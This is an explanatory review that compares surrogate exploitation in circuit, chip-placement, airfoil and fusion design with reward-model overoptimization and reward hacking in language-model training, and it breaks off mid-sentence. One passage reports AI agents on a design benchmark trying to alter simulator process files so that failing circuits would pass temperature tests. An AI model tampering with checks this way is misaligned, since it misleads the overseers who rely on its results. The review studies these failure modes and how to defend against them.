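Current sizing programs still rely on fixed topologies and corner tests. Kong, Song and colleagues (2026) describe one such program in *PVTSizing 2.0*. It looks for one set of component sizes that meets every specification at up to 45 corners. They tested it on four circuits with 14 to 42 design variables each.

To save time, the program usually simulates a design only at the typical corner, the corners that still fail, and a few others. It keeps a good result for each corner. These results may come from different designs, so passes at every corner do not prove that any single design works at all of them. The program therefore tests one design at all the corners before accepting it. All 40 runs succeeded within a ten-hour limit. The previous version succeeded in 38 runs, and five optimizers in Virtuoso, a commercial design package, succeeded in 20 to 23. The new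 program took 32 minutes on average and simulated about 1,500 combinations of a design and a corner.

A design that meets every specification at a corner gets the same score there however large its margin. This search stops once a design passes, whereas Drela's airfoil optimizer kept lowering the drag as far as it could. Stopping early probably limits how far a design moves into regions where the simulator is wrong, although an error could still help it pass. The final test would not reveal such an error because it uses the same simulator as the search, and Kong and colleagues did not build any of the circuits.

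A language model can also advise the optimizer on which components to change together. The optimizer decides how much to change them and simulates the result, so bad advice can waste time but can't get a failing circuit accepted. On the circuit with 42 variables, advice from GPT-6 Astra cut the average time from 1.21 to 0.73 hours. Advice from the older GPT-5.5 made almost no difference.

A language model that controls the whole design process can also try to tamper with the files the simulator uses. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) sets AI agents 50 circuit design tasks, which they work on with a simulator and other tools. A review of the benchmark found attempts to alter the temperature coefficients in the process design kit, the files that describe how a factory's components behave. If a simulated component no longer changes with temperature, a test at 125 °C is as easy as one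 at room temperature. The benchmark's developers then separated the agent from the evaluation. The agent can simulate freely in its own workspace, but only its finished circuit goes to a separate verifier. The verifier checks that the circuit is legal and has protected copies of the files and tests.

### Wire length in place of a finished chip

Digital chips present a different problem. A program can compute a score exactly, yet the score may have little to do with what engineers want. One example is chip placement, the step that decides where each part of a chip goes. The parts are a few large blocks called macros, such as memories, and thousands to hundreds of thousands of small standard cells. After placement, other programs distribute the clock signal, add amplifiers called buffers, and route the wires. Only then can engineers estimate the chip's speed, power consumption and area, so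 researchers usually judge a placement by a measure that is quicker to compute.

The usual stand-in is half-perimeter wire length. For each group of connected pins, the program draws the smallest rectangle that contains them and adds its width and height:

half-perimeter wire length = sum over all groups of (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

A group of three connected pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4) contributes 3 + 4 = 7. An even quicker version, macro wire length, counts only the macros and is available as soon as they are placed.

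Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms*, tested whether these measures predict the quality of the final design. Their benchmark, ChiPBench, has 20 circuits, including processors, a simple graphics chip and network controllers. They ran six macro placement programs on the eight circuits that contain macros, then completed each design with OpenROAD, an open-source set of chip design tools. The programs used simulated annealing, evolutionary search, gradients or reinforcement learning, and most tried to reduce an estimate of wire length.

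The table shows average results relative to OpenROAD's macro placer, which scores 1.00. Lower is better for every metric. A timing violation is the amount by which a signal arrives too late for the chip's intended clock speed.

| Program | Macro wire length | Final wire length | Worst timing violation | Total timing violation | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireMask-EA | 0.65 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
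| ChiPFormer | 0.68 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.36 | 1.02 |
| AutoDMP | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.54 | 1.01 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| DREAMPlace | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| MaskPlace | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

Five of the six programs shortened the macro wire length, by 14 to 35 per cent, but only AutoDMP shortened the wires in the final design. All six increased the power and the worst timing violation. MaskPlace had by far the longest macro wire length, yet its timing was the best of the six.

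Wang and colleagues also found that macro wire length correlated only weakly with final wire length, timing, power and area. Half-perimeter wire length for the whole chip correlated very strongly with final wire length, so it does work as an estimate. But final wire length correlated only weakly with timing, so a more accurate estimate of it would not have produced faster chips.

On ariane133, one of the processors, AutoDMP reduced macro wire length by 69 per cent and final wire length by 17 per cent compared with OpenROAD, but the worst timing violation almost doubled. Long wires slow signals down, and design tools compensate by inserting buffers. AutoDMP's layout received fewer buffers, which saved area and power but left some signals late. A chip can run only as fast as its slowest path allows, and a short total wire length does not guarantee that this path is fast. The slowest path in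 AutoDMP's layout had less wire than the slowest path in ChiPFormer's, but its delay was longer.

The researchers tested two programs that place standard cells, DREAMPlace and OpenROAD, on the 12 circuits without macros. DREAMPlace's half-perimeter wire length was 2 per cent shorter on average, but its total timing violation averaged 4.7 times OpenROAD's, a figure inflated by extreme cases. On one network controller, DREAMPlace improved the wire length estimate by less than 1 per cent, while its total violation was 22 times OpenROAD's.

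Part of the gap may come from the test. OpenROAD completed every design, and its later stages may work better with its own placements. Some of the other programs can't set a minimum distance between macros, and crowded macros caused errors in the later stages. The correlations also come from layouts that optimizers had already produced, so we can't tell from them whether wire length is a poor guide to any layout or a reasonable guide that fails once a program optimizes it. The study dates from 2024, so newer versions of the programs may do better. It did not include the learned placement method that Google researchers published in 2021, so its results don't directly address the dispute over how well that method works.

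Designers of analog circuits have faced a similar substitution. *AnalogToBi* (2026), from March, reports that studies of topology-generating programs had mostly checked whether the connections were valid, not whether the circuit worked. By November, *SAFTAC* (2026) was counting a generated circuit as a success only if it met every specification in simulation after sizing. That test takes much more computation than checking connections, but it measures something a user of the circuit would care about.

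For chip placement, Wang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to wires on the slowest paths, placing macros and cells together, and training a model to predict the final speed, power and area from the placement. This model would replace wire length as the score, much as learned surrogates already replace simulations of on-chip inductors. The score would be more relevant, but the optimizer could exploit the model's prediction errors.

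## Learned surrogate models and designs outside their data

A surrogate fitted to stored simulations is the engineering tool most like a reward model, especially in offline optimization, where engineers have a fixed data set and can't run new simulations during the search. Any error the surrogate makes outside the data therefore can't be corrected until the search is over.

### The error behind a perfect match

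Yang and colleagues, who searched for a permeability pattern that would give a required fluid pressure, explain the danger with a short piece of algebra. Let F(a) be the pressure that pattern a really produces at some point in the material, G(a) the surrogate's prediction, and D(a) = F(a) − G(a) the surrogate's error. If the required pressure is u, the squared miss is

(F(a) − u)² = (G(a) − u)² + 2 × (G(a) − u) × D(a) + D(a)²

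The optimizer minimizes only the first term on the right. If it brings that term to zero, the middle term is zero too, and the real miss equals the surrogate's error. Suppose the required pressure is 10. For one pattern, the surrogate predicts 9 and the real pressure is 9.2, so the squared miss is 0.64. For another, it predicts 10 but the real pressure is 14, so the squared miss is 16. The optimizer picks the second pattern because its predicted miss is zero.

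In their experiment, the gradient search's largest error was 757 when it started from a random pattern and 0.24 when a second network kept it to realistic patterns. A slower search based on random sampling reached a relative error of 0.038 with the same type of network, against 0.876 for the gradient search from a random start, so the surrogate itself was usable. The random start did less damage for materials with only two possible permeability values, where the error was 0.052. The paper reports one error for each method, rather than both the surrogate's predicted error and the simulated one, so the figures don't show how good the worst patterns appeared during the search.

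Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, carefully chosen changes that make a neural network give a wrong output. Bouchet and Vidal (2025) give an example in *Optimization by Directional Attacks*. An image-recognition network classified a photograph as a Samoyed dog with 88 per cent confidence. After they changed each pixel by at most a hundredth of its range, too little for anyone to notice, the network classified it as a crane with nearly 100 per cent confidence.

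Bouchet and Vidal use the programs that compute such attacks as steps in a design search, since both tasks involve finding a small change that moves a network's output in a chosen direction. The attacks were unreliable on their own, but they sped up a slower, more dependable search. The search's objective is the network's output, so faster progress is not evidence that the real designs would be better.

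### Few examples near the limits of performance

The best designs tend to lie where a surrogate has the least data. Song and colleagues describe this problem in millimetre-wave inductors, tiny coils on the chips used for 5G and car radar. If engineers choose coil dimensions at random, most of the coils have similar, ordinary performance, and few come close to the limits of what is possible. A search for the best coil moves towards those limits, where the surrogate has few examples to learn from.

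The "optimization illusion" occurs here, when the chosen coil meets its target only according to the surrogate. In one illustration, which plots quality factor (a measure of how little energy the coil wastes) against frequency, the predicted and simulated curves have similar shapes, but the peak has shifted far enough to miss the target. Networks that generate whole response curves can also produce a smooth, plausible curve that no physical coil could have.

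Song and colleagues therefore choose half of their training coils with a program that looks for coils whose predicted performance is as far as possible from that of any coil already in the data. The program simulates these coils and adds the results before the design search begins. Song and colleagues also simulate the final layout, and restart or adjust the search if the layout misses the target. For one inductor, the search reached a quality factor of 27.5 in about two minutes, not counting the time needed to simulate the 5,000 training coils. A genetic algorithm took 29 hours and reached 24.9.

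### Laser pulses for fusion

*Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues, 2026) gives a case where the gap can be measured. In this type of fusion, lasers compress a small fuel pellet, and the energy released depends on how the laser power varies over about three nanoseconds. The researchers ran the LILAC simulator a million times and fitted a surrogate to the results. Its average error on test data was 1.4 per cent.

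They also trained generators, networks that take a desired outcome and produce a laser pulse intended to achieve it. They trained these partly by passing each new pulse to the surrogate and penalizing any difference between the predicted and desired outcomes. They left this penalty out at first because an untrained generator produces pulses so unlike the data that the surrogate's predictions for them are unreliable.

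The main test started from 60 pulses that already performed well. The researchers aimed for 10 per cent more fusion energy from each without increasing the laser energy. They generated 20 candidates per pulse and kept the one with the largest predicted gain. The predicted gain had to be at least 10 per cent, and the candidate's mix of frequencies had to stay close to the original's. They then ran the chosen pulses through LILAC.

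| Generator | Gain the surrogate had to predict | Average gain in LILAC | Error in LILAC on ordinary test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, which refines a whole pulse from random noise | At least 10% | 17.74% | 2.07% |
| LSTM, which produces a pulse one value at a time | At least 10% | 2.79% | 2.01% |

Most of the gain predicted for the LSTM's pulses was not real. Even with the diffusion model, 14 per cent of the pulses failed to exceed the 10 per cent target. Both generators did almost equally well on the ordinary test, which was to match outcomes from the same kind of data they had trained on. The LSTM's weakness appeared only when it had to improve on pulses that were already good.

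Luna Gutierrez and colleagues also tried searching a surrogate directly, using 12 numbers to describe each pulse. The search often left the range of the data, and the outcomes missed their targets by 10 per cent, compared with 1.93 per cent for the diffusion model. They attribute the gap to 12 numbers being too few to capture a pulse's fine detail, so it does not measure exploitation alone. LILAC is itself only a simulator, and the researchers have not yet tested the new pulses in the laboratory. When they adapted their surrogate to 300 real laser shots, its test error was 8 per cent.

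### A surrogate that passed the check

Optimizing on a surrogate can also work well. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSIM*, trained a network to predict SPICE results for an amplifier from its connections and component sizes. They simulated 60,000 sets of sizes for each of 60 amplifier topologies, 3.6 million designs in all, and kept some topologies out of the training data. The network's average error was 9.0 per cent for new sizes of topologies in the training data and 14.3 per cent for the topologies left out.

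They then replaced SPICE with the network in a reinforcement-learning program that chose the component sizes for one of the unfamiliar amplifiers. The program met the design goals almost 13 times faster than with SPICE. The final design also met the goals when the team simulated it in SPICE.

The average error of 14.3 per cent is about ten times that of the fusion surrogate, so greater accuracy doesn't seem to explain this success. The goal was probably more forgiving, because the program had to meet a set of specifications rather than push one quantity as far as possible, as was also true of the transistor-sizing program of Kong and colleagues. The training data also covered wide ranges of every component size, so the search may have stayed among combinations similar to those in the data. But the result comes from a single amplifier, and the speed-up doesn't count the time taken by the 3.6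 million simulations.

### Penalizing uncertain predictions

If engineers can't buy new simulations, they can make uncertainty count against a design. For a quantity to be minimized, such as drag, the penalized objective is

minimize μ(x) + w × σ(x)

Here μ(x) is the surrogate's prediction for design x, σ(x) estimates how far off that prediction may be, and w sets the strength of the penalty. When the goal is to maximize the predicted quantity, the penalty is subtracted.

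Suppose a surrogate predicts a drag of 150 counts for airfoil A, with an uncertainty of 2, and 140 counts for airfoil B, with an uncertainty of 12. An optimizer that minimizes predicted drag alone would choose B. If it instead minimizes predicted drag plus w times the uncertainty, with w = 1.5, A scores 150 + 3 = 153 and B scores 140 + 18 = 158, so it chooses A. The scores are equal at w = 1, and any smaller weight would favour B. A very large weight would make the optimizer choose the airfoil with the least uncertainty, however high its predicted drag.

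Steltner and colleagues used a similar formula for their buckling panels, but there the spread came from real differences between panels, so more data would not have removed it. The uncertainty here represents what the surrogate has not learned.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the penalty to the RAE-2822, the airfoil from Drela's second test case, and to two thinner versions of it. The optimizer minimized the average drag at six Mach numbers from 0.71 to 0.76. They trained the surrogate on 17,386 flow simulations of 1,420 airfoils. It condenses each airfoil into 18 numbers and gives each number a spread. The program draws 16 random versions of these numbers, predicts the drag from each, and takes the mean as μ and the standard deviation as σ. They scaled the penalty so that the true drag exceeded μ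 + wσ in 5 per cent of the training cases.

The table shows how much each search reduced the average drag, in counts. The surrogate results are averages over five runs.

| Starting airfoil | Objective | Predicted reduction | Simulated reduction | Best reduction in a search with full simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinnest version, outside the training data | Prediction only | 22.6 | 12.7 | 33.5 |
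| | With uncertainty penalty | 33.2 | 26.9 | |
| Middle version | Prediction only | 19.8 | 16.0 | 23.4 |
| | With uncertainty penalty | 20.9 | 22.7 | |
| RAE-2822 | Prediction only | 92.9 | 65.4 | 91.5 |
| | With uncertainty penalty | 91.6 | 87.5 | |

On the RAE-2822, the search overstated its saving by 27.5 counts without the penalty and by about 4 with it. Results with the penalty also varied less from run to run, with a standard error of 6 counts instead of 23. The model assigned much larger uncertainties to the airfoils that the unpenalized search had chosen, which suggests that the penalty worked as intended.

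But the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect, because the unpenalized search used a different network, without uncertainty estimates. For the thinnest airfoil, both the predicted and the real saving were larger with the penalized search. A penalty steers a search away from some designs with good predictions, so part of the improvement probably came from the network or the course of the search.

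The searches were not fully offline either, because they simulated the flow around each candidate once, at cruising speed. The surrogate used the result to predict the drag at the other speeds. A penalized search took 7.7 hours, while one that used full simulations throughout took 41.6. Preparing the training data took another 830 hours, so the surrogate saves time only after about 25 searches.

Engineers can also estimate uncertainty by training several networks, called an ensemble, on different parts of the data and measuring how much their predictions differ. Researchers have also tried ensembles of reward models. In the airfoil work, an ensemble of six networks took about five times as long to train as the single network. On test data, the true drag exceeded the ensemble's upper limit in 9.2 per cent of cases and the single network's in 6.9 per cent. Both figures should have been 5 per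 cent.

### Detecting unfamiliar designs

A program can decide for each design whether to trust the surrogate, instead of adding a penalty. In *SmOOD*, Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues (2022) developed such a program with the aircraft manufacturer Bombardier. Their surrogates use 15 design variables to predict an aircraft's maximum take-off weight, the time it needs to climb to a set altitude, and the runway length it needs for a safe take-off.

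In the accurate simulation, a tiny change to the aircraft usually causes only a small change in performance, and the detector relies on this smoothness. The program makes small random changes to each design and records how much the surrogate's prediction and gradient vary. Large variations suggest that the surrogate no longer matches the simulation. A second model, trained on designs for which the true answer is known, uses these measurements to flag predictions that are likely to have unusually large errors.

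| Property | Share of bad predictions the detector caught | Share of flagged designs that really were bad | Reduction in error after simulating flagged designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum take-off weight | 91% | 72% | 47% |
| Time to climb | 93% | 70% | 45% |
| Runway length | 73% | 76% | 12% |

The system sends flagged designs to the accurate simulation, so it still needs some new simulations, but far fewer than a search without a surrogate. Simulating the full set of test designs took almost three hours, while the combined system took between 2 and 13 minutes. If no simulations were available, an optimizer could reject the flagged designs instead, but it would lose any good ones among them.

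Failing to catch even a few bad predictions can matter. Engineers at Bombardier pointed out that an automated design study ends with one best configuration, which then goes to managers and other teams. If an unreliable prediction led to that configuration, its inefficiency might go unnoticed for a long time.

### Keeping the search near the data

Two further methods discourage the optimizer from searching outside the surrogate's data. Conservative objective models do this while the surrogate is being trained. A trial search looks for designs that the unfinished surrogate scores highly, and training then lowers those scores while keeping the predictions for known designs close to their measured values. An unfamiliar design therefore needs strong support from the data to get a high score.

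Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, leave the surrogate alone and train a second network, the source critic, to distinguish designs in the data set from designs proposed by the optimizer. The critic gives higher scores to designs that resemble the data. The search then maximizes

f(x) − λ × (average critic score of the data − c(x))

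where f(x) is the surrogate's prediction, c(x) is the critic's score for design x, and λ sets the strength of the restriction. With λ = 0, the optimizer follows the surrogate alone. With a very large λ, it merely imitates the data. Yao and colleagues found no fixed value that worked best on all their tasks, so their program recalculates λ as the search proceeds.

One task was to design a molecule that repels water, with a score that penalizes rings of atoms. Only 2.7 per cent of the molecules in the data had two or more rings. The surrogate's typical error was 4.6 over the whole data set but 25.5 for these molecules. In one example, an unrestricted search returned a molecule with two rings, which scored poorly. With the source critic, the search returned a long chain with no rings and a true score of 22.1, nearly double the best score in the data, 11.3.

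Yao and colleagues compared 16 methods on eight tasks, which also included designing proteins and the body of a walking robot. When each method could submit only one design for a true evaluation, the source critic combined with Bayesian optimization (a search guided by a statistical model of the results so far) had the best average rank, 3.8, followed by conservative objective models at 5.5. The source critic's design beat the best one in the data on six of the eight tasks.

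Neither method was reliable on every task. When Yao and colleagues combined the critic with a gradient search instead, the average score on the molecule task fell from −5.4 to −68.6. Conservative objective models had the best average on that task, 30.8, but they scored −3,099 on a simple two-variable test function where the best value in the data was −13.

The number of true evaluations matters too, because a search that makes wild guesses can do well if enough of them are checked. When each method could submit 128 molecules and keep the best, ordinary Bayesian optimization averaged 135 and the version with the critic averaged 122. The version with the critic still had the better average rank over all eight tasks.

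### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

Each of these remedies relies on an uncertainty estimate, detector, critic or set of lowered scores that is also learned from limited data and can be wrong about the same designs as the surrogate. Suppose the true drag of airfoil B is 165 counts, but the surrogate predicts 140 with an uncertainty of only 3 instead of 12. B's penalized score is then 140 + 4.5 = 144.5, so it beats A's 153. An optimizer can therefore exploit uncertainty estimates that are too low as well as predictions that are too good.

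Ben Braiek and colleagues found this fault in Gaussian processes, which many engineers use because they supply an uncertainty with every prediction. For all three aircraft properties, designs with unusually large errors had no higher uncertainties than the rest, and their median uncertainty was slightly lower. The Bombardier engineers had met this problem in practice when they included the uncertainty in the search objective and overconfident estimates misled the optimizer.

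The airfoil results show a milder form of the fault. On held-out test data, 89.5 per cent of the true values fell inside the network's 90 per cent intervals, which is almost ideal. Yet in the search that started from the thinnest airfoil, some final designs had drag above the upper limit, even with the penalty. A test of uncertainty estimates, like a test of average accuracy, does not cover the designs an optimizer will choose. SmOOD's detection rates also come from designs sampled across the whole design space, so they may be too high for designs an optimizer has selected.

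Yang and colleagues suggest supplementing the learned uncertainty in airfoil design with a physics-based check, such as measuring how badly a predicted flow violates the equations of motion. This would warn engineers without relying on the training data. The check is unlikely to carry over to reward models because there are no comparable equations for a helpful answer, though this is an inference and not a published finding.

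## How optimization against a learned reward model fails

Engineers can check whether a surrogate has misled an optimizer by simulating the chosen design. To do the same for a language model, developers would have to ask people to judge thousands of answers at every stage of training, for every reward model they studied. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges. Many later experiments on overoptimization copy their setup.

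### A reward model in place of people

The large model came from the InstructGPT project and had 6 billion parameters. Its score, called the gold reward, stood in for true quality. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold reward as better. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

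They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, which leaves the policy itself unchanged. The reinforcement learning runs used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which changes the policy's parameters in many small steps. Most of these runs had no KL penalty. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

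To measure how far the answers had moved from those of the starting model, they used the square root of the KL divergence:

d = √KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Picking the best of n answers also changes which answers users see, and its divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

The logarithm is the natural one. Two formulas fit the gold reward, counted from the starting policy's average:

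best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficient a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how soon the gains turn into losses. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different curves rather than deriving them from theory. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using values of n up to 1,000, then predicted the gold reward for values up to 60,000.

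The following example uses illustrative numbers, a = 1 and b = 0.25, which do not come from any experiment.

| d | KL divergence | Answers per prompt, n | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at d = a / 2b, which here is 2, and returns to zero at d = 4, the distance reached by choosing the best of 24 million answers. Choosing that way would be no better than taking the first answer. Halving b would double both the peak reward and the distance at which it occurs. Few people would generate 24 million answers to a prompt, so cost alone limits how far best-of-n sampling can go. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the policy can keep moving for as long as training continues. The gold reward for reinforcement learning returns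 to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak, according to the second formula.

Reinforcement learning also requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward. Equal divergence therefore doesn't mean equal optimization across the two methods. The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores.

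"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests a different cause for each part of the curve. Random noise in the proxy makes its score rise faster than the gold reward, as in the optimizer's curse, but in the simplest case noise never makes the gold reward fall. The paper attributes the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

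### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies were less prone to overoptimization. In the reinforcement-learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every proxy, while b fell as the proxy grew. It fell smoothly enough that the peak gold reward could be predicted from the proxy's size.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

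A larger policy exploited the reward model about as much as a smaller one, whereas extra design variables in the airfoil and beam examples gave the optimizer more ways to exploit an error. The policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as the one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started out better. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, so the pattern may not hold for much larger policies.

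They found no tidy formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true qualities of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. The gain in true quality then satisfies

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared answers, and the best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above the average. The KL limit works similarly, because a policy with divergence K can do little better than pick the best of about e^K answers.

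The smaller of the two limits determines the gain. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of relevant data, moving further from the starting model can't help and may do harm. In this theoretical model, collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3 units.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy. With error-free labels, a √log M curve accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in M accounted for only 57 per cent, but a log M curve fit almost as well as the √log M curve. Returns diminish steeply on either curve, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only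 40 per cent. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they do not show whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning follows the same curve.

Direct alignment methods train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they can still overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements serving as the gold reward. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain.

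All gold-model experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the model that labelled its data, but they leave out the error that arises when people choose answers that only look right. Gao and colleagues point out that their setup can't capture this error, so it may understate how far real training goes wrong.

### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The policy that maximizes the usual objective, average reward minus β × KL, has a known form:

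probability of an answer ∝ its probability under the starting model × exp(reward / β)

Weakening the penalty quickly magnifies the reward model's errors. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model overrates one of them by 1. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the overrated answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, it becomes 22,000 times as likely. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derive an exact expression for the gold reward lost to errors in the reward model, which contains the same exponential factor.

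But the same exponential also applies to real differences in quality, so the penalty limits how far the policy follows the reward model, whether the reward model is right or wrong. Gao and colleagues saw this in their experiments. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same as without a penalty, so the effect was like stopping the run early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

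Early stopping is still useful if developers know when to stop. They can't judge this from the proxy's score, which keeps rising after the gold reward peaks. They need some gold reward or human judgement to choose β, just as an engineer needs true simulations to choose the weight of an uncertainty penalty.

The choice of algorithm also affects how much reward a policy gets at a given KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed the highest average reward that any policy could reach at each divergence, on a summarization task and a safety task. Best-of-n sampling came close to this limit throughout, while PPO and two other common training methods fell well short of it, even after a long search for good settings. But best-of-n sampling needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt to approach the limit at high divergence, which is impractical for a product.

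### Rare answers with enormous rewards

KL divergence is an average over everything the policy writes, so a policy can behave normally 99 per cent of the time, give a bizarre answer the other 1 per cent, and still have a small divergence. If the reward model gives the bizarre answer a large enough score, the policy's average reward can be very high.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a policy can earn very high reward while staying close to the starting model depends on how quickly high rewards become rare among that model's answers. A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed, like the normal distribution, if it falls at least as fast as some exponential. The paper proves that with heavy-tailed rewards, a policy can reach any average reward, however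 high, with a KL divergence from the starting model as close to zero as one likes.

For example, to raise its average reward by 10 through rare answers that each earn a reward of t, a policy must give those answers with probability 10 / t.

| Reward of the rare answers, t | How often the policy gives them | KL divergence if their starting probability is e^(−t) (light tail) | KL divergence if it is 1 / t³ (heavy tail) |
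|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0003 |

With the light tail, the penalty stays near 10 however extreme the answers are, but with the heavy tail it falls almost to zero as they become more extreme. If the enormous rewards are errors, users gain nothing, because the policy answers almost every prompt as it did before training.

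Existing reward models may not have this fault. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one gave roughly normally distributed rewards to 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and both reward models are now old. Capping the reward would fix the fault, but it would distort the reward for tasks where very large gains and losses are real, such as trading shares.

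Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Gao and colleagues, however, saw it fall, probably because errors and quality are not independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is normally distributed and the reward model is exact for very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors on middling ones. Although its errors average zero at every level of quality, nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, so a search for higher scores will miss the best answers.

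### Ensembles of reward models

In 2023, researchers tested whether several reward models together would be harder to exploit than one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores:

combined reward = mean of the five rewards − w × variance of the five rewards

If only one of the five models gives an answer a high score, the scores have a high variance and the answer loses reward. The researchers also tried using the lowest of the five scores, and the plain mean. Their setup followed that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

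With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold reward by about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. The penalized score and the lowest score led to no overoptimization, even with 12,500 answers per prompt, but the plain mean did when labels were noisy. With PPO, the penalized and lowest scores reduced the decline in gold reward, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without visibly hurting performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably limited the policy's improvement.

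Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained the same language model five times from different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models. All 25 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Those from the same run agreed more often and tended to overrate the same answers.

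An ensemble of reward models works better if its members come from different pretraining runs. On a summarization task, policies using a single reward model beat the starting policy in 85.3 per cent of comparisons. An ensemble from one pretraining run raised this to 87.3 per cent, and an ensemble from five runs to 90 per cent. However, pretraining a language model five times is expensive.

Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers formatted as lists to about 50 per cent, compared with 8 per cent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained for factual accuracy instead, the summaries became short and omitted numbers, which left less to get wrong. All five members rewarded these patterns, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the errors. If five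 models each give a reward of 3 to an answer that deserves 1, the variance is zero, so a penalty based on it is also zero.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show theoretically that if the errors of the reward models in an ensemble are independent and average zero, the policy trained on their mean approaches the one trained on the gold reward, and the remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n models. If the models share an error, adding more of them only makes the ensemble converge on that error.

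### Discounting doubtful updates

More recent methods try to prevent reward hacking with a single reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from how a common training algorithm uses rewards. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. An error that flips the sign of an advantage therefore moves the policy in the wrong direction, while an error that changes only the size makes the policy's step too long or too short.

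Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could change. The last layer of a reward model computes the reward as a weighted sum of many internal features. The smallest change in the weights that would flip the sign is

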